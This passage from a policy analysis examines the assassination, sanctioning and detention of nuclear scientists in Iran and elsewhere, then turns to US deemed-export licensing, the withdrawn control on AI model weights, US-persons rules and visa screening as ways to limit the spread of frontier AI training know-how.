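| Gerald Bull, working for Iraq | March 1990 | Often attributed to Israel, unsolved |
| Four Iranian scientists | 2010–12 | Attributed to Israel |
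| Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran | November 2020 | Widely attributed to Israel |
| Between 10 and 19 Iranians | June 2025 | Israel, which named 11 |
| Leaders of an Iranian defence research body, and others | From February 2026 | US-Israeli strikes; no agreed count |

### Egypt and Iraq

In 1962 Egypt tested rockets that German engineers, some of them veterans of the V-2 programme, had helped to build. Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, responded with threats and with bombings that killed Egyptian workers and badly injured a German secretary. In 1963 a Swiss court convicted two men working for Israel of threatening an engineer's daughter.

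Most of the Germans left Egypt within a few years, so intimidation may have worked. But West Germany also offered some of them jobs at home, and Egypt was short of money and never worked out how to guide its rockets. As foreigners on contracts, the Germans could also leave much more easily than scientists working in their own country.

El-Mashad, an Egyptian physicist in Iraq's nuclear programme, died violently in a Paris hotel. That year, according to Jordan and Whitlark, Mossad allegedly bombed the home and firm of Mario Fiorelli, an Italian engineer, as a warning to Europeans helping Iraq. None of this stopped work on Iraq's reactor, which Israeli aircraft destroyed in June 1981. Iraq then began a larger and more secret effort to build a bomb.

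Bull was a Canadian artillery engineer, not a nuclear scientist. He was developing a giant gun for Iraq when a gunman killed him in Brussels. The project soon collapsed, but British customs officers also seized parts of the barrel within weeks of his death, so it is hard to say whether Iraq could have finished the gun without him.

### Iran from 2010 to 2026

Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers in Tehran killed four people linked to Iran's nuclear programme: Masoud Alimohammadi, Majid Shahriari, Darioush Rezaeinejad and Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan. Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani survived an attack in November 2010. Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's nuclear weapons work in the early 2000s, was killed in an ambush in 2020. Counts of scientists killed before June 2025 range from six to ten. *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*, from the Institute for Science and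 International Security, gives six, and Jordan and Whitlark's data give ten since 2007. Some of the difference may come from unexplained deaths, such as that of Ardeshir Hosseinpour, who died in Isfahan in 2007 in disputed circumstances.

Israel acted openly in June 2025. It began a twelve-day war on the 13th, and the next day the Israel Defense Forces (IDF 2025) announced that they had killed nine senior nuclear scientists and experts. The IDF's list later grew to 11, while the institute counted 19 deaths in all. It could not connect the other eight people to Iran's known weapons organisations, although one had done some work relevant to computer codes for nuclear weapons and another was an antenna specialist whose research had military uses. A third was the wife of a man on Israel's list, and a fourth was an AI expert who may have died only because of an explosion in a neighbouring building.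 Airwars cites a lower count of at least ten from the Council on Foreign Relations. It also reports that a strike on 13 June killed the 17-year-old son of Mohammad Reza Sedighi Saber, an explosives specialist who died in another strike 11 days later.

Tobey (2012), in *Nuclear scientists as assassination targets*, described such killings as acts of desperation by states that see no military or diplomatic option. That doesn't fit 2025, when Israel killed scientists and bombed nuclear facilities in the same operation.

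The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. Salem and Shalev (2026), in *Before winding down the war*, report that the first strikes killed Hossein Jabal Amelian, chairman of the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research, known by its Persian initials, SPND. Western governments accuse SPND of preserving the knowledge needed for a nuclear bomb, while Iran says its nuclear programme is peaceful. Iran International's *Research chief of Iran suspected nuclear weapons program killed in airstrikes* (2026) reports that a strike on 28 March killed SPND's head of research, Ali Fouladvand, and members of his family.

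The dead also included less prominent people. Salem and Shalev describe the funeral of Mohammad Reza Kia, about whom they found little except a few research papers and the fact that he had been a doctoral student. An Israeli security source told them that "every link in the nuclear production chain is a target". On 15 June, AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026) reported a deal to halt the fighting.

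That month, Iranian state television blamed Israel for the death in Nice of Ali Ehsanian, an Iranian AI researcher. Ben Ari (2026), in *Mystery surrounds the death in France of Iran's 'AI pionener'*, notes that the circumstances had not been made public, so the accusation remains unverified.

### Whether the knowledge died too

Supporters of the killings argue first that Iran lost knowledge it couldn't replace. The institute's study makes the most detailed case. The 11 people on Israel's list were 60 on average. Nine had worked on the Amad Plan, Iran's nuclear weapons project, which officially ended in 2003 or 2004, and at least six had been senior managers at SPND. The institute argues that because the programme was so secretive, probably only a few people knew how all the parts were meant to work together. Israel also destroyed a copy of the project's archive.

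But these people had more than twenty years to pass on what they knew. The institute quotes from records of committee meetings in 2003, which Israel took from Tehran in 2018 and Iran calls forgeries. At those meetings, Amad's leaders discussed how to preserve the project while shrinking it. Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi wanted to document all the work done so far, and Alimohammadi wanted to keep good staff. Ten of the 11 also held university posts, and the institute describes the graduates they trained as a pool of recruits for secret work.

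Iranian officials disagreed about the damage. One claimed that hundreds of scientists could replace those killed. The president of Shahid Beheshti University, which had lost five, said that restoring their contributions would take time but that others could fill their places. The second account seems more believable, and experts cited by WHMI in 2026 also thought that Iran could replace the people but would find the lost expertise harder to rebuild. In open science, co-authors' output fell only slightly when a leading researcher died suddenly, but a small secret team may have nobody else who knows the work.

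MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument that people can forget how to build a weapon applies only if the designers leave no trained successors. The killings removed experienced people and perhaps some of their records, but Iran's universities had been training successors for a generation.

### Fear and added security

Killing one scientist may frighten many others. The institute thinks this made the 2025 campaign more damaging than earlier attacks. During the war, Israel sent warnings over social media to a much larger group of scientists and offered rewards to informants, so anyone who joined a secret project had to worry about airstrikes and about colleagues informing on them.

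The public evidence doesn't show much deterrence. Abbasi-Davani became head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization the year after the attack he survived, and shortly before his death he said on television that he would work on nuclear weapons if asked. A strike on Fouladvand in June 2025 killed his wife, and he was still SPND's head of research nine months later. But both men had spent their careers in the programme, and the news wouldn't cover a young engineer who quietly took a job in the oil industry instead.

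Some scientists may not be free to leave. In *Stop killing Iranian nuclear scientists*, Hecker and Milani point out that Iran's own government has intimidated and imprisoned nuclear scientists. Threats from abroad can do little to sway a scientist whose employer would treat resignation as disloyalty.

Fear can also slow a programme by making it more secretive. Leo Szilard complained that secrecy slowed the Manhattan Project. After the war, the US Atomic Energy Commission feared kidnapping enough to review trips to Europe by anyone with access to high-level atomic secrets, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog. Nobody seems to have a reliable estimate of how much such precautions have slowed Iran's programme.

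Attacks on nuclear programs also create problems for other countries. In JNS's *Iran: IAEA must condemn US, Israeli strikes before inspecting nuclear sites*, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, says that his country built facilities underground to protect them from attack. An underground plant takes longer to build, but other states have more trouble seeing what happens inside it once it is finished.

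### Why nobody can measure the delay

Joshua Zarka, an Israeli ambassador, gave the clearest official estimate in June 2025, when he said the deaths had set Iran's programme back "by quite a number of years", according to Dawn. He also claimed that Iran would find it almost impossible to make weapons from any material and equipment that survived the bombing. Zarka did not explain how he reached his estimate, and his government had just carried out the attacks. Independent analysts told reporters that Iran had other scientists and that the killings could only delay the programme.

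IAEA inspectors' reports provide a partial check because they record how much uranium Iran enriched. Between early 2010 and late 2013, Iran more than doubled its number of installed centrifuges, despite the deaths of four scientists. It had also begun enriching some uranium to 20%, a large step towards the 90% suitable for a weapon.

Enrichment sped up again after Fakhrizadeh's death in November 2020. Within days, Iran's parliament passed a law that ordered enrichment to 20% and threatened to restrict inspections. Iran resumed 20% enrichment in January 2021, cut back inspectors' access in February and began enriching to 60% in April. George Perkovich, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, had urged Iran's leaders to avoid serving the assassins' aims and to work with the incoming Biden administration to revive the 2015 nuclear deal.

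The killing may have made the law easier to pass, but it wasn't the only cause. The bill was already before parliament, and Iran had been exceeding the limits in the nuclear deal since 2019, after the United States withdrew from it. Iran raised its uranium enrichment to 60% just after sabotage at the Natanz plant.

Faster enrichment also doesn't prove that the killings failed, because many of the dead had worked on other things, such as explosives and computer models of a nuclear explosion. Inspectors can't measure a team's understanding of bomb design the way they can weigh uranium. It is also uncertain whether Iran had an active weapons project to delay. American intelligence agencies long held that Iran had stopped its organised weapons work in 2003, while the institute believes the work continued on a smaller scale, partly inside universities.

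The other attacks on the programme make the effect even harder to isolate. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer virus wrecked centrifuges at Natanz, and international sanctions tightened over the next two years. In 2025 and 2026, bombs hit enrichment plants and scientists' homes in the same campaigns. IAEA chief Rafael Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that his agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged facilities, according to Business Standard's *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear sites hit in US strikes* (2026). A shortage of scientists might have contributed, but so might a shortage of money or fear of another air raid.

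The delay also depends on which part of the programme would take longest to restore. Suppose Iran needed four years to rebuild its enrichment plants and two years to assemble a new design team. The team would be ready first, so the killings would add no delay. But the IAEA says Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. If Iran still had that uranium and could finish enriching it within a few months at a small hidden plant, it would have to wait for the design team, and the killings could add most of two years. Zarka's claim is more plausible in the second case. Nobody outside Iran can tell which case is real, because inspectors haven't been able to check the uranium since the June 2025 attacks.

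Jordan and Whitlark conclude that killing scientists may delay a programme but is unlikely to end it, and might strengthen a government's wish for nuclear weapons. The dead become martyrs, which can increase support for the government. PressTV's *Iran says US-Israeli attacks, assassinations cannot destroy nuclear capabilities* (2026) reported that an Iranian delegation told the IAEA's board in September 2026 that no amount of force could destroy the country's nuclear capabilities. An attacked government would probably say this even if it were false.

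### What inspectors lost

The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors from Iran for their safety by the end of June 2025, according to the Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk (2026). Inspectors now visit the Bushehr power station but not the bombed sites. In November 2026 Grossi said that the agency couldn't tell where Iran's nuclear material was or what had happened to it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). Iran wanted a wider political agreement before inspectors returned, and some Iranians were calling for their country to leave the Nonproliferation Treaty. The United States had offered $20 million for information about the programme.

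The bombing probably explains most of the lost access, since it endangered the inspectors and damaged the places they used to visit. But the killings give Iran another reason to keep inspectors out, because inspectors interview scientists and learn who does what. In January 2012 Iran's delegation at the United Nations claimed that assassins might have used information from IAEA interviews and from the UN sanctions list. No public evidence has confirmed this, but a government could decide without proof that naming its experts is dangerous.

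### Sanctions and detention

Governments have also used sanctions to put pressure on individual scientists. Sanctions usually freeze any assets a person has in the countries that impose them and bar people there from doing business with that person. They often include a travel ban.

These measures seem to have had little effect on the best-known Iranians. The Security Council sanctioned Abbasi-Davani in 2007, and four years later he was running the country's atomic agency. A physicist with no foreign bank account has little money to lose to sanctions. Sanctions may matter more to younger researchers who hope to attend conferences or work abroad, but the people sanctioned tend to be senior.

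Several scientists died after governments had sanctioned them. The US Treasury sanctioned Tehranchi in 2019, and he was killed in June 2025. The State Department publicly described Sedighi Saber's explosives work the month before his death, and it sanctioned Fouladvand in October 2025, about six months before he died. This doesn't show that Israel chose its targets from the lists. The US and Israel may have relied on the same intelligence, and Israel had the archive it took in 2018. Even so, an Iranian scientist on such a list today has reason to fear being killed as well as having his accounts frozen.

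A scientist can also come under pressure from both a foreign government and their own. Shahram Amiri, an Iranian nuclear researcher, disappeared in Saudi Arabia in 2009 and turned up in the United States. He said that American agents had kidnapped him, while American officials said that he had come freely and provided information. He returned to Iran in 2010 to a public welcome, but the authorities later imprisoned him and in 2016 hanged him for spying.

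### When a scientist is a lawful target

The legal debate over the June 2025 killings is mostly about whether a civilian who designs weapons takes part in the fighting. In an armed conflict, each side may attack the other's armed forces, including any scientists who belong to them. Civilians are protected except "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". That wording comes from a 1977 treaty that neither Israel nor Iran has joined, but most lawyers regard the rule as customary law that binds both.

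In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published guidance that sets three conditions for an act to count as direct participation in hostilities. First, the act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy. Second, it must cause that harm directly. Third, it must be designed to help one side and hurt the other.

The main disagreement is about the second condition. The ICRC says the harm must follow in a single causal step, so weapons research doesn't normally qualify, just as factory workers who make shells remain civilians on their way to work. But a footnote records that some experts the ICRC consulted had doubts about extreme cases, such as nuclear weapons experts during the Second World War.

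Michael Schmitt, one of those experts, sets out the argument for Israel's position in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025). He thinks the test should be how critical a person's work is to the use of force. Under that test, a scientist with a key part in an advanced nuclear weapons project could be a lawful target, even if the government had forced him to take part. Schmitt leans towards the view that the attacks were lawful but says he doesn't have enough facts to decide.

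An article in JUSTICE (2026), a journal published by an association of Jewish lawyers, defends the attacks more firmly. It says some of the targets were military scientists and the civilians at SPND were using exceptional expertise to build nuclear weapons for use against Israel. The intelligence behind those claims remains secret.

Marten Zwanenburg, a professor of military law, reaches the opposite conclusion in the Lieber Institute's *Select IHL Issues Arising from the Israel-Iran Conflict* (2025). He cites the record of a 2006 meeting where several experts insisted that nuclear weapons experts had been considered protected since the Second World War, however valuable their work. He also doubts that any scientist today matters as much as Robert Oppenheimer did. Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Reactor* (2025) goes further and argues that deliberately killing the scientists was a war crime.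 Iran's government also alleges grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions.

The legal defence of the killings and the argument that they work depend on much the same claim, that the scientists were hard to replace. Killing an irreplaceable scientist might delay a bomb for years, and it is easier to argue that his work was decisive in the conflict. Both arguments are much weaker if hundreds of others could do the job. Iranian officials' boast about replacements therefore supports their legal case, while Israel's claim of lasting damage supports its own.

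A lawful target's wife and children are still protected as civilians. An attacker must take precautions to spare them and must not attack if the expected civilian deaths would be excessive compared with the military advantage. These rules pose a serious legal problem for strikes on family homes, whether or not the scientist is a lawful target.

The killings in Tehran between 2010 and 2012 are harder to defend because Israel and Iran were not then in a generally recognised armed conflict. In peacetime, human-rights law allows a state to kill someone only when strictly necessary to protect life from an imminent threat, and a physicist driving to work doesn't pose one. The scientists were also never charged or tried, so they had no chance to dispute the evidence against them. If a state didn't have to wait until a nuclear attack was imminent, as a defender of the killings might argue, any government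 could kill foreign scientists over weapons that might not exist for years, if ever.

### Whether this could enforce an agreement

The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked. The Nonproliferation Treaty gives no state permission to attack a member's scientists, and Israel isn't a party to it, so the finding didn't make the killings enforcement of the treaty. The board can refer a breach to the Security Council, as it later did with Iran. The Council can then impose sanctions or authorise force, but it didn't authorise these attacks. In a petition on Völkerrechtsblog, international-law scholars warned against using force to impose agreements on states.

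Sanctions that the Council imposes on named individuals are closer to enforcement than killing is. An agreed body decides on them under a public rule, and it can lift them if the state returns to compliance or the wrong person was sanctioned. Killing can't be reversed, and it punishes people for knowledge that the treaty never forbade them to have.

An agreement that relied on lists of skilled people would therefore need firm limits on who could see the names, and a promise by its members not to harm the people listed. Without these protections, even a state that intended to comply would have good reason to hide its scientists.

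## Deemed-export rules and licensing records

An employer in the United States sometimes needs a government licence to explain its work to a foreign employee, even if the employee also works there. The law treats the explanation as an export to the employee's country, called a deemed export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues the licences. This control is much less severe than sanctions or violence, and it doesn't require anyone to publish a list of scientists. But it excludes nearly everything a frontier laboratory knows about training models.

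### How the rule works

The rule covers technology, which the University of Pittsburgh's *EXPORT (EAR 734.2(B)(1) AND ITAR 120.17)* defines as specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. This includes blueprints and formulae, but also "skill training" and "working knowledge", and therefore tacit knowledge. The rule also covers the source code that people write and read, but not the object code that a computer runs.

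In most cases an employer needs a licence to share technology with a foreign colleague only if the technology is on the Commerce Control List and the list restricts it for the colleague's country. The employer doesn't need a licence to share published information or the results of fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. A company that keeps its results secret for commercial reasons can't rely on the fundamental research exclusion.

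SLAC's *Deemed Export*, a page for staff at the US national laboratory, lists ways technology can be released, including conversations, hands-on training and looking at equipment in a way that reveals how it works. A talk at a whiteboard can therefore require a licence, even if no document is shared.

The deemed-export rule applies only to foreign persons, a category that excludes some people born abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* page lists naturalised citizens and permanent residents of the United States as outside the rule. The University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* also lists protected individuals as outside it, a legal category that includes refugees and people with asylum.

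For everyone else, a release counts as an export to the country where the person most recently gained citizenship or permanent residency. A physicist who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The rules on arms exports are stricter. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, they treat a release as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship.

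### Three engineers in one laboratory

Suppose three classmates from a Chinese university join the same frontier laboratory in California. One is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, one is a permanent resident, and one has become an American citizen. The laboratory's robotics group has an infrared camera design that the U.S. government restricts for export to China.

| What the laboratory wants to share | Engineer on a work visa | Permanent resident | Naturalised citizen |
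|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted camera design | Licence needed | No licence | No licence |
| Advanced chip technology restricted for China since 2022 | No licence, because of an exemption | No licence | No licence |
| Secret recipe for training a frontier model | No licence | No licence | No licence |

Before the first engineer arrives, her employer must certify on the work-visa petition whether the job will need an export licence, as New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* explains. There is no equivalent form for the other two, who may have the same skills and family ties to China.

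The training recipe could be worth far more to a laboratory in Beijing than the camera design. But no entry on the control list appears to cover methods of training general-purpose AI models, so the laboratory that has the recipe can teach it to all three.

If the first engineer learns the camera design under a licence and then goes home, she would need another licence to explain it to her new colleagues, because SLAC's list includes conversations abroad. The US government would have trouble learning of such a conversation, and more trouble punishing her for it. The definition of a release in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) once also included applying abroad "personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States", which describes much of what any returnee does at work. SLAC's list does not include applying such knowledge.

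### Why chip engineers need no licence

The closest precedent for a rule on AI know-how is the October 2022 US restriction on exporting advanced chips, the machines that make them, and the related technology to China. It exempted deemed exports, so an American company needed a licence to send its chip designs to Shanghai but not to show them to a Chinese citizen working in its own office.

The bureau made this choice with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and the National Security Council. The bureau told auditors that the security benefits of employing skilled foreigners outweighed the risk that some Chinese employees would unlawfully pass technology to China. *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats from China’s Military-Civilian* (2024), an audit by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, reports that public comments mostly supported the exemption.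 Commenters said that a licence requirement would hurt recruitment, force experienced people out of their jobs and disrupt planning. At least some of these comments came from companies that would have had to apply for the licences, but the departments responsible for considering the threat from China's army agreed with them.

The auditors objected that the bureau relied on companies to control what their employees could see and had no programme to check whether those controls worked. They did not object to the exemption itself. The bureau first declined to write a plan for reducing the risk, then accepted the auditors' recommendation in August 2024.

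The Commerce Department kept the exemption when it tightened the chip rules in December 2024. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) notes that the new restrictions on technology for high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, did not apply to deemed exports. Four departments therefore reached the same result across two rounds of rules, which makes it harder to argue that leaving out employees was an oversight.

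### The short life of the control on model weights

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, shortly before leaving office. The rule would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere, and it added model weights to the control list for the first time. The new entry, 4E091, covered closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes these models as "advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", so the entry did not cover models whose weights anyone could download.

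Law firms that analysed the rule said companies based in favoured countries needed no deemed-export licence for their regular employees. A Chinese citizen at an American laboratory could therefore have kept working with the weights, but sending them to Beijing would have required a licence. The bureau never enforced the rule, so nobody tested the limits of the employee exemption.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The rule formally remained law for another eighteen months. GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the announcement was a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. A formal replacement went to the White House for review in February 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security withdrew it in March,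 according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

The rule that limits Chinese developers' rental of chips abroad finally removed 4E091, the entry for model weights, when it took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), it also requires licences for chip exports to five countries where the bureau fears smuggling, including Malaysia and Singapore. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms the removal of 4E091 and of a related rule on weights produced abroad. Neither law firm mentions a new control on weights or an end to the exemption for chip employees.

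American policy has moved back towards controlling computing power. That suits an agreement with a compute cap fairly well, but it leaves model weights without their own entry on the export control list.

### What the licensing records show

Deemed exports seem to be a small part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's work. The bureau processed 1,026 deemed-export cases in fiscal year 2001 and 1,016 in 2002, according to its *Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2002*. The auditors counted 189,814 decisions on export licences of all kinds between fiscal years 2018 and 2022, or about 38,000 a year. If deemed-export cases had stayed near their 2002 level, they would have made up less than 3% of that yearly average.

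Of those decisions, 24,048 concerned exports to China, and the bureau approved 17,801 of them, or 74%. CSET's *BIS Best Data Practices Part 1* points out that applying is slow and expensive, so firms usually don't apply if they expect a refusal. The approval rate therefore doesn't show that three-quarters of what companies wanted to export to China was harmless. This problem is probably worse for people than for goods. A laboratory that expects a refusal may give the project to someone else or hire a different candidate, and neither decision appears in any licensing record.

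The auditors also checked a sample of 76 of the approved China licences and found none that broke the bureau's rules. If the sample is treated as random, that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 4%, or roughly 700 licences. The auditors tested whether officials had followed their procedures, not where the goods or designs eventually went.

Licences have become slower to get. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China industry survey* (2026) cites the bureau's figures for all licences, in which the average processing time rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 days in 2025, while the number of applications processed fell by nearly 20%. The council represents companies that want faster licences, but Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) also describes a slowdown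 and attributes it partly to staff turnover and a long government shutdown. CSET gives an average of 79 days for fiscal year 2022, so the two series may not cover the same applications.

Adding staff doesn't seem to have prevented the slowdown. The bureau had 585 positions in fiscal year 2024, after growing by 45%, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025). Figures in the bureau's annual report imply an average wait of about 39 days in 2002, almost exactly the same as in 2023.

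Much of the new funding is for enforcement, which has concentrated on goods and software. The largest penalties that Miller & Chevalier describes from 2025 and early 2026 were about $252 million for Applied Materials, over chipmaking machines sent through South Korea, and $140 million for Cadence Design Systems, over chip-design tools that went to a Chinese military university. None of the cases the firm highlights is about an employee who learned something at work, and conversations, unlike shipments, usually leave no record.

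### The rule on what Americans may do

A separate rule restricts certain kinds of work by "US persons", regardless of what they know or where they learned it. The term covers American citizens, permanent residents and protected individuals anywhere in the world, and anyone in the United States.

eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, the government's continuously updated online text as it stood in August 2026, forbids US persons to support certain activities without a licence. These include nuclear explosives and missiles in some countries, chemical and biological weapons anywhere, and military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. "Support" includes taking a job that the person knows may assist one of these activities. The bureau must refuse a licence if the work would make a material contribution to one of the weapons, and it will normally refuse one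 for military intelligence.

Training AI models is not on the list. An American who goes to Hangzhou to train a general-purpose language model doesn't need a licence under this rule unless she knows her work may help with something on the list. If she knows that a Chinese military intelligence agency will use the model, she needs one, even if everything she contributes comes from published papers.

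The rule also covers advanced chips, but more narrowly than many people feared when the bureau added them in October 2022. ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* warned then that engineering research for Chinese chip and supercomputer companies would become very difficult, if not impossible, for US persons. The current rule mainly covers shipping or servicing items for chip production in China. It excludes office work. It also excludes employees of companies based in the United States or allied countries, unless a Chinese company owns a majority of the employer. An American engineer can therefore repair a machine in an advanced Shanghai chip plant for a Dutch employer, but needs a licence to do the same repair for a Chinese one.

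The US-persons rule affects the three engineers in almost the opposite way from the deemed-export rule. The naturalised citizen can see the restricted camera design without a licence, but he would need one to work on missiles if he moved to Beijing. The engineer on a work visa needs a licence to see the design, but she stops being a US person when she goes home, so the US-persons rule no longer applies to her.

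### Which routes the rules reach

| Rule | Route A: returns from a frontier laboratory | Route B: joins a project in a third state | Route C: the team at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deemed exports | Restricts what she may learn, but only for listed technology and only if she isn't a permanent resident or citizen | Applies if the project gives her restricted US technology | No effect |
| US persons | Applies if she is still a US person and does a listed activity | Same conditions | No effect |
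| 4E091 (never enforced, now removed) | Would have covered weights she took with her, but not her skill | Would have covered weights sent to the project | No effect on weights trained at home without US technology |

Neither surviving rule covers the ordinary case on route A, in which an engineer learns to train frontier models in California and then takes an AI job in their home country. Many of the China-educated researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang found still working in the United States have probably become permanent residents or citizens by now, so even a much wider deemed-export rule would often not cover the people with the most experience.

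The US-persons rule may be a more useful model for route B. A forgoing state could require its citizens to get a licence before helping with a forbidden training run anywhere in the world. The state wouldn't have to stop anyone from leaving, and its citizens could still take other AI jobs abroad. But it would have to find out what they were working on inside foreign companies, and it could do little to punish someone who never came back.

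### Whether to license training methods

Those who want to extend the deemed-export rule to AI can point to an inconsistency in American law, which restricts the design of an advanced chip but not a training method that lets a laboratory get the same result with half as many chips. Some of these methods are specific enough to identify. For example, a laboratory could keep its recipe for mixing training data in a single file and record who has opened it. The government could use a licence requirement to let a foreign engineer work on one part of a model while keeping her away from the most valuable documents. It would also have a legal basis for acting on a leak that the laboratory preferred to keep quiet.

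The main difficulty is deciding what to restrict. A rule on chips can use measurable properties such as processing speed, but many training methods work on both a permitted small model and a forbidden large one. If the rule covered only methods used in training runs above 10^26 operations, an engineer could learn the same methods on a smaller model without a licence, but a rule for models of every size would cover much of the industry. The set of restricted methods would also keep changing, because a method stops being restricted as soon as anyone publishes it, even a rival laboratory in China.

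The objection about skill is harder to answer. An engineer who learns to diagnose a failing training run by sitting beside a skilled colleague gains working knowledge, which the definition of technology already includes. To comply fully, the laboratory would have to keep her away from the person best able to teach her. That would probably reduce the knowledge she took back to her home country, but it would also make her much less useful to the laboratory.

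The burden would depend on how many people needed licences and how long they waited. At the 2025 average, a new engineer would wait 62 days to see the recipe. If the recipe was useful for six to twelve months, between a sixth and a third of that time would have passed. If the frontier laboratories together needed 5,000 new licences a year, the bureau would receive about 13% more applications than usual, and its officials would have to judge methods that few people outside the laboratories understand. Some researchers would go to a country without such a rule, and losing enough of them would bring the frontier state closer to what happened at Göttingen.

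A company would also have trouble planning around licensing decisions, because they depend heavily on who is in office. The Bureau of Industry and Security boasts in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* that it granted only 16 new licences to companies on the US Entity List, a blacklist, in the last three quarters of 2025, after the previous administration had granted more than 2,100. Those licences were for companies, and the two periods differ in length, but a similar change could leave an engineer unable to do a job she had held for years.

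Finally, a new rule can't make people forget what they already know. This objection is strong at first but weakens as that knowledge goes out of date, which probably happens much sooner for data mixtures and settings than for skill at repairing large training runs. A rule adopted well before an agreement took effect would therefore protect recipes much better than one adopted the same day.

A rule covering a short list of documents and source code seems more workable than one covering "training methods" in general. It would leave out most tacit knowledge, but it would be clear enough for an engineer to know when she was breaking it. The bureau would have to check that the laboratories were limiting access to those files. In 2024 its auditors found that it wasn't making such checks on chip companies.

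## Evidence on visa screening and exit bans

Deemed-export rules limit what a foreign engineer may learn once she has a job in the United States. She can't come at all if the United States refuses her a visa or her own country bans her from leaving. Economists have studied the effects of American visa policy in some detail. The Chinese government has published some of the rules for its recent travel controls, but nobody seems to have measured their effects.

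### How the United States decides who may come

Under American immigration law, consular officers must refuse a visa if they have reasonable grounds to believe the applicant is coming to break export-control law. For applicants in sensitive fields, the officer can ask Washington for a security check called Visas Mantis. GAO reported in 2004 that these checks took 67 days on average for science students and scholars. By the end of that year the average was about 15 days, which means that much of the delay had been administrative.

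Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed in May 2020, bars Chinese graduate students and researchers from getting student or exchange visas if they have studied at, worked for or received money from an organisation that supports "military-civil fusion". This is China's policy of using civilian research for military purposes. The proclamation exempts undergraduates, permanent residents and people in fields that the US government considers harmless.

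The government doesn't publish its list of institutions, so applicants may not learn that theirs is on it until an officer refuses them a visa. *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students* (Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk, 2021) estimated that the proclamation could stop 3,000 to 5,000 Chinese students a year from starting graduate degrees in science and engineering, roughly a sixth to a quarter of the 19,000 or so who normally do. The State Department recorded about 2,000 refusals under the proclamation in fiscal year 2021, but that count leaves out anyone who didn't apply because they expected to be refused.

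Policy then changed direction twice in one summer. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. By August, during trade talks with China, Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. Students deciding where to do a five-year doctorate could not rely on either statement.

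In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, the main work visa for skilled foreigners. His proclamation set the fee for twelve months, with an option to extend it. The fee applied to workers outside the United States, and officials later said that students already in the country who changed to H-1B status were exempt. A frontier laboratory could therefore hire a Chinese engineer finishing a doctorate at Stanford without paying the fee, while a hospital recruiting a doctor from Manila had to pay it. The fee doesn't distinguish risky applicants from harmless ones, and the richest AI companies can afford it most easily.

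From December 2025, consular officers also reviewed H-1B applicants' social media accounts. In February 2026, a new rule gave better-paid applicants more chances in the H-1B lottery. This favours senior AI engineers, who have the most know-how to take home later.

### Britain's clearance scheme

Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) screens people by what they plan to study. Foreign postgraduates and researchers in sensitive subjects need a certificate from the Foreign Office before they can get a visa. Applicants describe the planned research, its funding and their background. The certificate covers a particular course or post, so a student who changes topic may need another. Citizens of the European Union, the United States, Japan and several other countries are exempt.

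When the scheme began in 2007, it covered only knowledge useful for weapons of mass destruction. The government extended it to advanced conventional weapons in 2020 and to researchers as well as students in 2021. The Guardian reported that refusals rose from 13 in 2016 to 128 in 2020 and 1,104 in 2022. The wider scope explains at least part of that rise. The figures don't measure how many of the refused applicants would have passed on sensitive knowledge.

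ATAS is fairer than Proclamation 10043 to someone who enrolled at eighteen in a university with military ties and now wants to study medical imaging. It is also easier to get around, because an applicant could truthfully describe a doctoral project on training large models with fewer chips as research on saving energy.

### Chinese nationals in the national laboratories

The US Department of Energy oversees 17 national laboratories. Some design nuclear weapons, but much of the labs' work is open science. In January 2026, eleven senators asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright to ban Chinese citizens from working in the labs. ANI, citing The Epoch Times, reported that about 3,200 Chinese nationals, not counting permanent residents, had received approval to work there in fiscal year 2024.

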